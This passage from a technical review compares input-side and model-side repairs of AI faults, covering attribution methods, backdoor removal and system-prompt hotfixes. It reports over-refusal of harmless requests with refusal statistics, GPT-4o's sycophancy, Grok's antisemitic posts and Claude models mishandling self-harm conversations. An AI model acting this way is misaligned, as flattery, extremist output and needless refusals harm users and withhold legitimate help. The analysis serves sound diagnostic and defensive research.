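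The first map missed the circle and highlighted general features of the class. This is unsurprising, because *Learn to Rank*'s explainer had learned what the original classifier relied on and gets no information from the classifier when it draws a map. The researchers then adjusted the explainer on the image for up to five steps, using gradients from the altered classifier, and the map moved toward the circle with each step. Three steps take about half a second per image, compared with 0.016 seconds for the first map.

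The paper shows this in example images and doesn't report how often refinement found the circle. The researchers also knew what to look for, while an engineer might dismiss a bright spot beside a pair of sunglasses. The test does show why an engineer should recompute explanations after a model update, since someone who relied on the first map would have edited the sunglasses and left the circle in place.

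### What an attribution score leaves out

Even current, correctly computed attributions often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). They also cite an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), which they interpret to mean that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so users must choose which requirements to give up.

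For repair, one common requirement already causes trouble. Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as they do for integrated gradients. Suppose a model's output is a sum of separate contributions from its features, and one feature is the strength u of a watermark, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full strength). Two such models might differ only in the watermark's contribution:

h₁(u) = u

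h₂(u) = u + 4u(1 − u)

In both models, the watermark contributes 0 when absent and 1 at full strength, so SHAP and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give it a score of 1. Fading the watermark to half strength lowers its contribution to 0.5 in the first model but raises it to 1.5 in the second. The score therefore doesn't show whether an edit will help or do harm.

This argument assumes that the model's output can change nonlinearly between the baseline and the real input, as a neural network's can. In that case, the engineer can't predict the effect of a partial edit from the score alone. A direct perturbation test avoids the problem by measuring the effect of a specific edit. The engineer fades the watermark by half and runs the model, without needing a general definition of importance. Even missingness bias doesn't invalidate the result if the repair will use exactly the same edit,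 because the test then includes any harm from the edit itself. But the result applies only to that edit on that input, and the engineer still has to decide which edits to try.

Gradients have a similar weakness, because they describe small changes and repairs often make large ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study this for internal components. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate what activation patching would show if an internal value a changed by δ:

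M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

Here M is the output score. The largest part of the error is usually ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of M. They divide its size by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

If R is close to 1, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. For example, if M(a) = a − a² and a changes from 0 to 1, the gradient predicts a rise of 1, but M doesn't change, and R is exactly 1. R takes little computation, so an engineer can calculate it first and run the full test only where R is high. The same algebra applies to a change in pixels, although Zhang and Wang tested it only on internal values.

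### Ordinary failures of language models

Planted cues don't show how often explanations help with failures that nobody designed. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied 926 failures of small open models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 billion parameters on the agent tasks and 0.6 billion on the rest. Their analysis has four steps:

1. Four language models propose the first wrong token in the answer, and people check the proposals.
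2. The researchers look for a replacement token that would have put the answer back on track.
3. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens, wrong minus right, among the input tokens. This gives a heat map over the prompt and the answer so far.
4. An attribution graph then traces how these contributions pass from layer to layer, which can reveal causes that the heat map doesn't show.

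They kept only failures with a score difference above 1, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Suitable for analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | Heat map sufficient in most cases |
| GAIA2 | Long agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | Heat map sufficient in most cases |
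| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | Heat map sufficient in most cases |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | Many cases unexplained even by the graph |

The heat map revealed the cause of 34 of 57 suitable failures sampled from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and gave no indication of it in the other 23. The researchers classified the type of failure only if the heat map or the graph had explained it. They classified 18 of 21 failures on IFEval, 24 of 34 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH.

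These proportions depend on who reads the maps. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators chose the same category for 71% of IFEval failures, 50% of MATH failures and 47% of EvalPlus failures. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a larger EvalPlus sample. Engineers who haven't agreed on criteria might therefore disagree about whether a map shows a cause.

The proportions also leave out most failures. On the three benchmarks in the sample, about 23% of failures were suitable for analysis, and the heat map explained about 60% of the sample, so Tan and colleagues found a visible cause for perhaps one in seven of the failures they collected there. On IFEval and GAIA2, the most common obstacle was the second step, finding a single replacement token that led to a correct answer. The researchers found no such token for about two thirds of the failures on those two benchmarks.

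That obstacle may help in choosing what to repair. If changing one token corrects the answer, the model can already do the rest of the task, so a change to the prompt may be enough. If no single token does, the model may lack the ability, although a better prompt could still change more than one token.

The most common type of explained failure on all four benchmarks was giving too little weight to relevant words. For example, when asked for a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan without commas, the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, although it did in a larger one. Of 20 IFEval failures, 70% were of this type, 5% involved too much weight on irrelevant words, and 25% involved both.

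Deleting or masking text can help when irrelevant words have too much influence, which was the more common problem on EvalPlus and GAIA2. When a relevant instruction has too little influence, deleting or masking text can't help, but an engineer could repeat, move or reword the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest using the heat maps to adjust prompts, but didn't test whether the adjusted prompts gave correct answers.

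Failures that only the graph explains are harder to repair by changing the input. In one example, the prompt told the model to repeat the request first and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First" instead of an opening bracket. The heat map showed strong influences in both directions. The graph showed the bracket slightly ahead at layer 16 and "First" overtaking it in later layers. An engineer might try removing the instruction to repeat the request once the model has followed it, but the graph doesn't show whether that would work.

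Neither analysis explains numerical errors well. In one MATH failure, the model had to calculate 1.0175 to the 20th power, which is about 1.415. It wrote 1.4 correctly and then 0 instead of 1. The fault lay in the calculation, and the prompt had no misleading word to remove. Tan and colleagues think that explaining the error would require tracing individual neurons, whereas their graphs add up all the values at each position in a layer. In another MATH failure, almost all the influence came from a marker at the start of the text and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. Removing or emphasizing words is unlikely to repair such failures. Asking for smaller steps might help with arithmetic, since the researchers had turned off the models' written reasoning on this benchmark.

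*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by You, Zeng and colleagues, proves that rules in AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation that Tan and colleagues used, can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose a rule divides the credit for every multiplication equally between its two factors. In 2 × (3 × 4) = 24, the 2 receives 12, but in (2 × 3) × 4 it receives 6. An input edit would have the same effect on both networks, so at least one set of scores must be a poor guide to that effect.

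### Predicting what an edit will do

A repair designer mainly needs to know whether a particular edit will change the model's behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanation tools on this question in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their software, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behavior in a language model's answers, then makes 5 to 15 different edits to the prompt and samples new answers after each. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which CHIVE can check.

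A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the first model's internal values. None of the tools improved its predictions overall, for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predicting models. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The output helped the predictor in some cases, including the coding error, and misled it in others.

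This result doesn't directly apply to heat maps, because the three tools were of a different kind. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviors were fairly simple, and that internal tools might help more with complex ones such as deception. For input-side repair, though, simple behaviors with a cause in the prompt are the most relevant cases. A reader who sees only the conversation is also a useful baseline, because if reading the prompt carefully suggests the same edit, the tool has added nothing to the repair.

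### Can good results make up for a wrong explanation?

There is good evidence that a repair can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Zooming in often helped vision-language models even though the usual reason given for it was wrong. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the model no longer preferred its original wrong token. With AttnLRP scores, this took 1.7 masked tokens on average and succeeded every time. With scores from a simple gradient method, it took 3.7 and succeeded in 96.7% of cases, even though in the comma example that method had highlighted words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean" instead of the rule against commas.

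That test counted an edit as successful if the model moved away from its original error, even if the new token was also wrong. It also had no sham edit, such as masking random words, to show how easily the model's output changed. A test of whether a repair works has to count correct answers and use the controls described at the start. If a repair passes such a test on new cases from the same source as the inputs it will receive in use, the gain is real whether or not the explanation is correct.

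An engineer with a wrong explanation loses a reason to expect the repair to work on inputs from elsewhere. Suppose the white circle appears in the upper left corner of every test picture of sunglasses. One engineer, with a correct explanation, paints over the circle. Another, relying on a map that wrongly highlights the sky, crops off the top of the picture. Both repairs remove the circle, so they might score equally well. If the circle later appears at the bottom, only the first repair will still work. Testing more pictures with the circle in the upper left would narrow the margin of error but could not reveal this difference.

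A correct explanation can also help researchers anticipate failures that test results don't show. The anomaly detector in the previous section looked reliable until the researchers analyzed its dependence on fine-grained noise, which led them to try a different resizing method.

An engineer can check an explanation by using it to predict results on inputs that differ from the original failures. With the sunglasses, this would mean moving the circle, changing its color, and removing the sky while leaving the circle in place. With a language model, following CHIVE's procedure would mean sampling 30 answers per prompt, or 450 answers for 15 edits, and the margin of error on each measured rate could still be as large as 18 percentage points. If the predictions fail, the repair may still be worth using on inputs like those in the test, but the engineer should test it again whenever the inputs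 or the model change.

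## Input changes compared with changes to the model itself

An engineer with access to a model's weights or internal values can correct the model itself by editing the values it computes during a run, editing its weights or training it further. These changes did better than input changes in two earlier comparisons, one on pictures with false cues and one on wrongful refusals. But few studies test both kinds of change on the same fault, so many comparisons must rely on separate experiments.

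### Bias in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models 111 real résumés of IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied only the names and pronouns on each résumé, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

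The instructions seemed to work when the prompt contained little besides the résumé. But when the researchers added job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's public careers page, the models favored Black candidates over White ones and, usually by a smaller margin, women over men.

The internal edit acts on the model's activations. Using a separate set of artificial prompts, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for each group at every layer. The difference between two groups' averages, rescaled to length one, gave a direction u for race and another for gender. During a run, the edit replaces each activation a with

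a′ = a − (a · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Every candidate then has the same neutral value in that direction. The table shows the gap between interview rates for Black and White candidates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favor Black candidates.

| Model | Simple prompt | Company details added | Company details and internal edit |
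|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

The instructions stayed in the prompt throughout, so the last column measures their effect together with that of the edit.

Commercial models had the same problem. With Meta's details in the prompt, the average gap was 8.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell to 0.2 when the prompt asked for brief reasoning before the answer, but rose to 7.2 when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An engineer who tested only the brief-reasoning prompt would have thought the bias was gone. A search of the models' written reasons found no mention of race or gender, so reading them would not have revealed the bias either.

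These results show that the edit holds up better than an instruction, but deletion is a stronger input change, and the paper doesn't test it on the names. Without names and pronouns, the paired résumés would be identical, so the gap would disappear. However, deletion leaves other clues in place. In a second experiment, the résumés had no names but listed an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favored the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. The edit reduced these gaps to 2.1 and 1.0 points, now favoring the mostly White colleges, although its race direction came from prompts that didn't use colleges as a cue. Deleting the college would also work, but an employer might want that information.

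The averages in the table make the edit look more precise than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. With the edit, Mistral's gap ranged from 3.2 points in favor of White candidates to 1.8 in favor of Black candidates, depending on the instruction. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 1.9 points rather than 0.6. The largest remaining gap with Meta's details was 5.4 points, between men and women with Gemma-3 12B. The edit also lowered that model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.7 points, and the other three models' scores by 0.1 to 1.1.

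The edit also made Gemma-3 12B recommend more candidates for interviews. With company details, it had recommended 48.3% of White candidates and 58.6% of Black candidates. After the edit, both rates were about 67%, higher than either group's rate before. The edit must therefore have changed something besides the use of race and gender.

### Correcting only when a condition holds

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) try to limit such side effects in image classifiers. They start from an existing method, P-ClArC, which uses the same formula as the hiring edit. Here u is the direction that represents an artifact, such as a band-aid in a photograph of a mole, and b is the average value along u for images without the artifact. P-ClArC assumes that u carries no other information, which is often wrong. For example, if a classifier recognizes horses partly by the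 striped hurdles they jump over, suppressing the direction for hurdles may also suppress stripes, which the classifier needs to recognize zebras.

Their version, R-ClArC, runs the network once and applies the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the network's first answer is a class that often appeared with the artifact in training, or when a separate detector finds the artifact. The table shows accuracy on photographs of skin lesions under the first condition. For the last column, the researchers pasted a light reflection onto every photograph, because reflections were one of the false cues in the training data.

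| Network | Correction | Clean photographs | Photographs with pasted reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 83.3% | 50.1% |
| ResNet18 | Always on | 61.0% | 45.1% |
| ResNet18 | Only for linked classes | 83.3% | 59.5% |
| VGG16 | None | 79.5% | 20.1% |
| VGG16 | Always on | 63.8% | 56.8% |
| VGG16 | Only for linked classes | 78.2% | 47.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 85.3% | 57.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Always on | 51.5% | 51.7% |
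| EfficientNet-B0 | Only for linked classes | 78.6% | 65.7% |

The constant correction lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 16 to 34 points, far more than the input-side repairs described earlier usually do. The condition prevented most of this loss. Using the detector instead also preserved accuracy on clean photographs, but it helped less with the pasted reflections, probably because the detector missed some of them.

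The best condition varied. Bareeva and colleagues planted a green box as a backdoor trigger in a test with drawings of birds. With the detector as the condition, ResNet18's accuracy on pictures with the box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by about a point. With the class condition, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. No version of the correction stopped the backdoor in the other two networks. A single direction may not capture everything a network has learned about an object. Covering the box in the picture avoids that problem, though the paper doesn't test this.

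An input change can use the same kind of condition. Februus, the backdoor defense described earlier, cuts a region out of every picture and so damages some clean traffic signs. A detector that first checked for a trigger could prevent some of that harm, but it would also let through any trigger it missed.

### Editing the weights with the help of an attribution

The edits so far have to run every time someone uses the model. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* changes the weights once instead. It needs at least one image with the false cue and a copy with the cue removed, so someone has to make the input edit before the method can begin. It then works as follows:

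1. Integrated gradients compare the two images, with the corrupted image as the baseline. The software computes attributions for every layer. Within each layer they add up to the same total, the difference between the two predictions, so the layers can be compared.
2. The software picks the layer where the attribution is largest in the direction that an edit can change.
3. It adjusts that layer's weights so that the features of the corrupted image produce the output that the clean image would have produced. The adjustment is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors, chosen to disturb other associations as little as possible.
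4. It repeats these steps until the two predictions are close enough or the loss of overall accuracy reaches a set limit.

The table shows results for networks with planted backdoors.

| Correction | Cleaned images used | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | ImageNet, attack success | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9% | 93.7% | 87.2% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 13.2% | 91.6% | 21.9% | 68.4% |
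| Edit to the last layer | 1 | 2.6% | 92.9% | 3.0% | 67.9% |
| Edit to layers chosen by attribution | 1 | 1.3% | 93.7% | 1.6% | 66.8% |
| Edit to layers chosen by attribution | 20 | 0.3% | 93.6% | 0.1% | 68.8% |

Always editing the last layer is a good control because it makes the same kind of edit without using an explanation to choose the layer. This control produced nearly all of the improvement. With one cleaned image, choosing layers by attribution lowered attack success by a further 1.3 or 1.4 points, but on ImageNet it also lowered accuracy by about a point.

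On CIFAR-10, the weight edit worked about as well as Februus, which changes the input. The triggers and networks differed, so the results can't be compared more closely. Februus can be used without knowing the trigger, but it has to process every picture. The weight edit adds no computation when the model runs, though making the edit requires an example of the trigger.

The weight edit also worked on triggers in positions not used for the correction. The researchers trained a network with triggers in several places, then corrected it using one image with the trigger at the bottom right. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to 6.4% for triggers in that position and to 9.0–9.5% for triggers in three others. A fixed rule that painted over the bottom-right corner would have missed the triggers in those other positions.

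### Training the benefit of a crop into the weights

Input changes can also supply training data. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, used crops to train Qwen vision-language models to recognize small details without cropping. Software selected regions that contained an object and covered less than a tenth of a photograph. Large teacher models received only the enlarged region, wrote questions about it and voted on the answers. The smaller Qwen models then received the whole photograph with a box drawn around the region, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for matching the teachers' answer. After training on 74,000 such questions, they answered without boxes or crops.

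The crops contributed to the gain. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 64.9% across six benchmarks. Training on 10,000 questions that a teacher wrote from whole photographs raised the average to 66.9%, while training instead on 10,000 written from crops raised it to 70.9%.

On ZoomBench, the full training raised the same model's accuracy from 37.9% to 58.1%. A perfect crop would have raised the untrained model's accuracy to 63.1%, so training captured about four fifths of that benefit. The crop still helped after training, raising accuracy further to 73.4%. ZoomBench is a favorable test, though, because Wei and colleagues built it with the same procedure as their training data.

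In *Q-Zoom*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) retested the 4-billion-parameter version of the trained model and added a zoom. The table compares the two sets of results on V\*, the benchmark of small objects in large photographs.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Tested by Wei and colleagues | Tested by Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.1% | 83.2% |
| Trained with crops | 92.7% | 88.5% |
| Unchanged, with a zoom | 88.0% | 91.6% |
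| Trained with crops, and with a zoom | – | 94.2% |

Each group found that its own approach worked better. Training beats zooming by nine questions out of 191 in the first column, and zooming beats training by six in the second. For zooming, the first group let the model call a cropping tool, while the second used Q-Zoom. The unchanged model's scores also differ by six questions, so neither lead is strong evidence. The gains from the two approaches partly overlap in the second column, where zooming added 8.4 points to the unchanged model and 5.7 to the trained one.

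Q-Zoom changes both the input and the model. Two small networks use the vision-language model's internal values to decide whether to crop the image and where, and the researchers also fine-tuned the language part of the model on about 7,000 difficult examples. Most of the gain on V\* came from the crop. When they limited Qwen3-VL-4B to 576 image tokens, the crop alone raised accuracy from 62.3% to 82.7%, and fine-tuning added one more point.

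Training can't replace a zoom that brings in new information. As Wei and colleagues point out, a model can learn to use pixels it already receives, but not to recover detail that resizing has removed or to know what a web search would return. Results on the 8K images of HR-Bench, which lose much of their detail in resizing, fit this account. Training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy only from 68.8% to 71.4%, and Q-Zoom then raised it to 80.5%.

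A model that learned to zoom in training may gain little from zooming during use when no detail is missing. Wei and colleagues had two such models, DeepEyes and Thyme, answer without zooming. Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell by only 2.0 points for DeepEyes and 0.6 points for Thyme.

### Training away wrongful refusals

Rewording a prompt that a model wrongly refuses leaves the cause of the refusal in the weights. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace that cause to safety training, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and the model can learn to refuse that as well. To isolate this wording, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet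 legally. After safety training, one model refused 71% of these harmless requests, but only 45% when GPT-4o had reworded them to be much less like the originals.

The remedy is to include these harmless versions in safety training, paired with helpful answers. The table compares 248 of them with about 22,000 general examples, using a version of Llama 3 with most refusals removed. The first three result columns show how often the model refused harmless requests, and the last shows how often it complied with harmful ones.

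| Harmless examples used in safety training | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless but alarming requests refused | School mathematics refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 16.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The gain over general examples probably overstates the benefit, because a model that refuses nearly all school mathematics is a weak baseline. A fairer control is the same set of requests after rewording made them less like the originals. With those, the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary requests, compared with 21% for the close matches, so the match with the harmful requests matters.

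Like rewording, this training remedy gives up some safety for helpfulness, since the model answered more harmful requests than it did after training with general examples. The experiments used different models and prompts, so we can't tell from them which approach has the better tradeoff. Only someone who controls the safety training can use the training remedy, but it adds no work when the model is in use. Rewording needs an extra call to a language model for each prompt it changes.

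### Cost per query and the break-even point

Changes made during use can add a lot of computation. Kulkarni and Weng (2024) report in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* that most existing defenses that protect image classifiers during use took 8 to 500 times as much computation as an ordinary run. These defenses guard against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors. Some defenses change the input and others change the model.

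Their own defense is an internal edit that takes about twice the computation. It runs the model once to get a provisional answer, then again with the neurons that matter little for that answer switched off. This raised accuracy under attack by 2.6 to 4.9 points on three benchmarks. The usual alternative is to train on adversarial examples. One strong method takes 150 to 200 times as long as standard training but adds no computation to each query.

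The table compares several of the changes discussed so far by the access they require and the resources they use to run. The figure for ViCrop, the attention-guided cropping method, comes from Shi and colleagues' tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Change | Access needed | Added work per query |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Prompt only | Extra input tokens |
| ViCrop | Attention values | Speed falls to 42% on documents and 15% on large photographs |
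| Internal edit for hiring bias | Activations in every layer | A small calculation for each token and layer |
| R-ClArC | Activations in one layer | Part of a second run when the condition holds |
| Attribution-guided weight edit | Weights | None |
| Training with crops | Weights | None |

Whether to pay for each query or for retraining depends mostly on how many queries the system will receive. Suppose an ordinary query costs $0.002 to run and an input-side repair doubles that, while retraining costs $30,000 including data and testing (all figures here are invented). If R is the retraining bill, c the added cost of the repair and p the share of queries that receive it, retraining pays for itself after

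N = R / (p · c)

queries. If every query receives the repair, N is 15 million, which a service with 100,000 queries a day reaches in 150 days. If the system repairs only the fifth of queries where the first answer looks doubtful, N rises to 75 million, or 750 days. The company may well have switched to a newer model by then, and that model might need retraining of its own.

Errors can matter more than computing costs. Let d be the number of extra errors per query with the input-side repair compared with the retrained model, and e the cost of each error. The break-even point becomes

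N = R / (p · c + e · d)

Suppose that every query receives the repair, each error costs $1, and the repair causes one more error per 1,000 queries than retraining does. Retraining then pays for itself after 10 million queries, or 100 days. If retraining causes the extra error instead, it pays for itself after 30 million queries, or 300 days. If retraining causes two extra errors per 1,000 queries, the cost of those errors cancels the savings on computing, and retraining never pays for itself.

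## Prompt instructions as quick fixes in released products

A company that discovers a fault in a released model may need a repair within hours, long before it could retrain the model. The quickest option is often to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation. In the cases below, companies mostly diagnosed the fault from user complaints, transcripts or training records rather than from attributions.

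### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

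OpenAI's explanation changed over the following days. Just after the prompt change, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the system message used at launch had unintended effects but that the company had found an "antidote", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded. That message had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI later blamed training instead. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both its training and its system prompts.

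Both explanations could be right, because an instruction to adapt to the user might have a stronger effect on a model trained to please. Telling them apart would require testing both the old and new models with each of the old and new prompts, and OpenAI published no such test. For less than a day, the prompt change was the only fix in place, and OpenAI published no figures for its effect. Its account also covers only ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how the updated model behaved through the application programming interface (API), where developers write their own prompts.

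A control group alone would not have caught the problem. Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Flattery can raise approval, so it can look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery.

### Grok's instructions, removed and restored

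The system prompt itself was a source of trouble for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users complained of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Late on July 7, a software update accidentally restored some old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic and other extremist messages. According to The Decoder, these instructions encouraged politically incorrect statements and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X.

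The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old instructions, reorganized the software and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI based its diagnosis on an investigation of what had changed in the software, and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted by Wccftech. But the model had followed the instructions, and removing them from one product didn't change how it would respond to similar ones elsewhere. The new prompt still included an instruction to assume bias in the media, so it's unclear from this episode whether that instruction had contributed to the behavior.

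Grok 4, a newer model, had two other faults that month. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI traced both faults to the model's reasoning and searches, then changed the prompt. The most relevant new line was an instruction to rely on independent analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of earlier versions (Willison, 2025). xAI later said that Grok 4 no longer looked up Musk's views, but a company statement is weaker evidence than measurements of how often the model did so before and after the change.

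A company may fix one model's prompt but not another's. After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI removed an instruction from Grok 3's prompt that allowed politically incorrect statements, but The Decoder found a similar instruction in Grok 4's prompt, which allowed such statements if they were well supported.

### Goblins in GPT-5.5

OpenAI carried out a much fuller diagnosis when its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and rose again with GPT-5.4. Staff then found that a personality option called Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. These figures imply about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

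The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, but it couldn't explain goblins in conversations that didn't use it. OpenAI therefore examined its training records, comparing outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favor the creature outputs in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, possibly with help from later training on the model's own outputs. The two rates might have risen together for another reason, so training a model without the Nerdy reward would be a stronger test.

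OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training when staff found the cause. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed goblins, so the company added an instruction to the prompt. As quoted by Willison (2026), it bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to an article quoted on Slashdot, the instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words but not in the prompts for earlier models.

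OpenAI gave no figures for the instruction's effect, but it published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, so anyone could run the same tasks with and without them and compare how often creatures are mentioned. OpenAI describes adding the instruction only to Codex. A developer using GPT-5.5 with a different prompt would get the model's habit without the instruction against it.

### Instructions that come and go in Claude's prompts

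Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can compare versions. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, identified several short "hot-fixes" in the Claude 3.7 prompt, such as instructions to count letters step by step and avoid hackneyed imagery in poems. The Claude 4 prompt dropped all of them. Claude 4 still counted the R's in "strawberry" correctly, so Breunig inferred that training had replaced the instructions. This is plausible, but one question is a weak test, and Anthropic didn't confirm why it removed them. The Claude 4 prompt also added a hot-fix, an instruction not to open a reply by praising the question.

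Removed instructions can also return. Claude Opus 4.6's prompt told the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) suggests that the instruction was removed because the newer model no longer overused these words. The instruction was also absent from Fable 5's prompt but returned in Fable 5.1's in September 2026. Opus and Fable are different models, so this may not be a relapse. However, a fault that one model has lost can still appear in another.

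Anthropic may still use an instruction that it has deleted from the published prompt. Fable 5's prompt allowed Claude to end abusive conversations after one warning, but this rule is missing from Fable 5.1's published prompt. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about the rule, and the model described similar rules and attributed them to an unpublished part of its instructions. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the company publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

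### The same model with and without its prompt

Comparing a product's behavior before and after a new instruction can't isolate the instruction's effect, because companies often change several things at once and users may ask different questions once a fault has made the news. A company could instead randomly assign conversations to the old or the new prompt, with a third group receiving a sham edit, an irrelevant instruction as long as the real one. OpenAI and xAI reported no such trial for the fixes above.

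Anthropic's safety tests compare the same model through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with one. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's policy experts reviewed simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found that the model sometimes suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, although research hasn't shown that these reduce the urge. It also sometimes offered a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned, or described self-harm as an effective way to cope. Anthropic then updated the claude.ai system prompt to address these behaviors.

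The table shows the share of such conversations that each model handled appropriately throughout. The first three rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a report on the model's tests, and the other three from Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
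| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Every model did better on claude.ai than through the API, and only Sonnet 4.6's gain is so small that it could easily be due to chance. These are the best figures available here for a prompt repair in a real product, but they measure the effect of the whole prompt, not just the instructions added to fix these faults. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen conversations separately, can also have different settings on claude.ai and the API.

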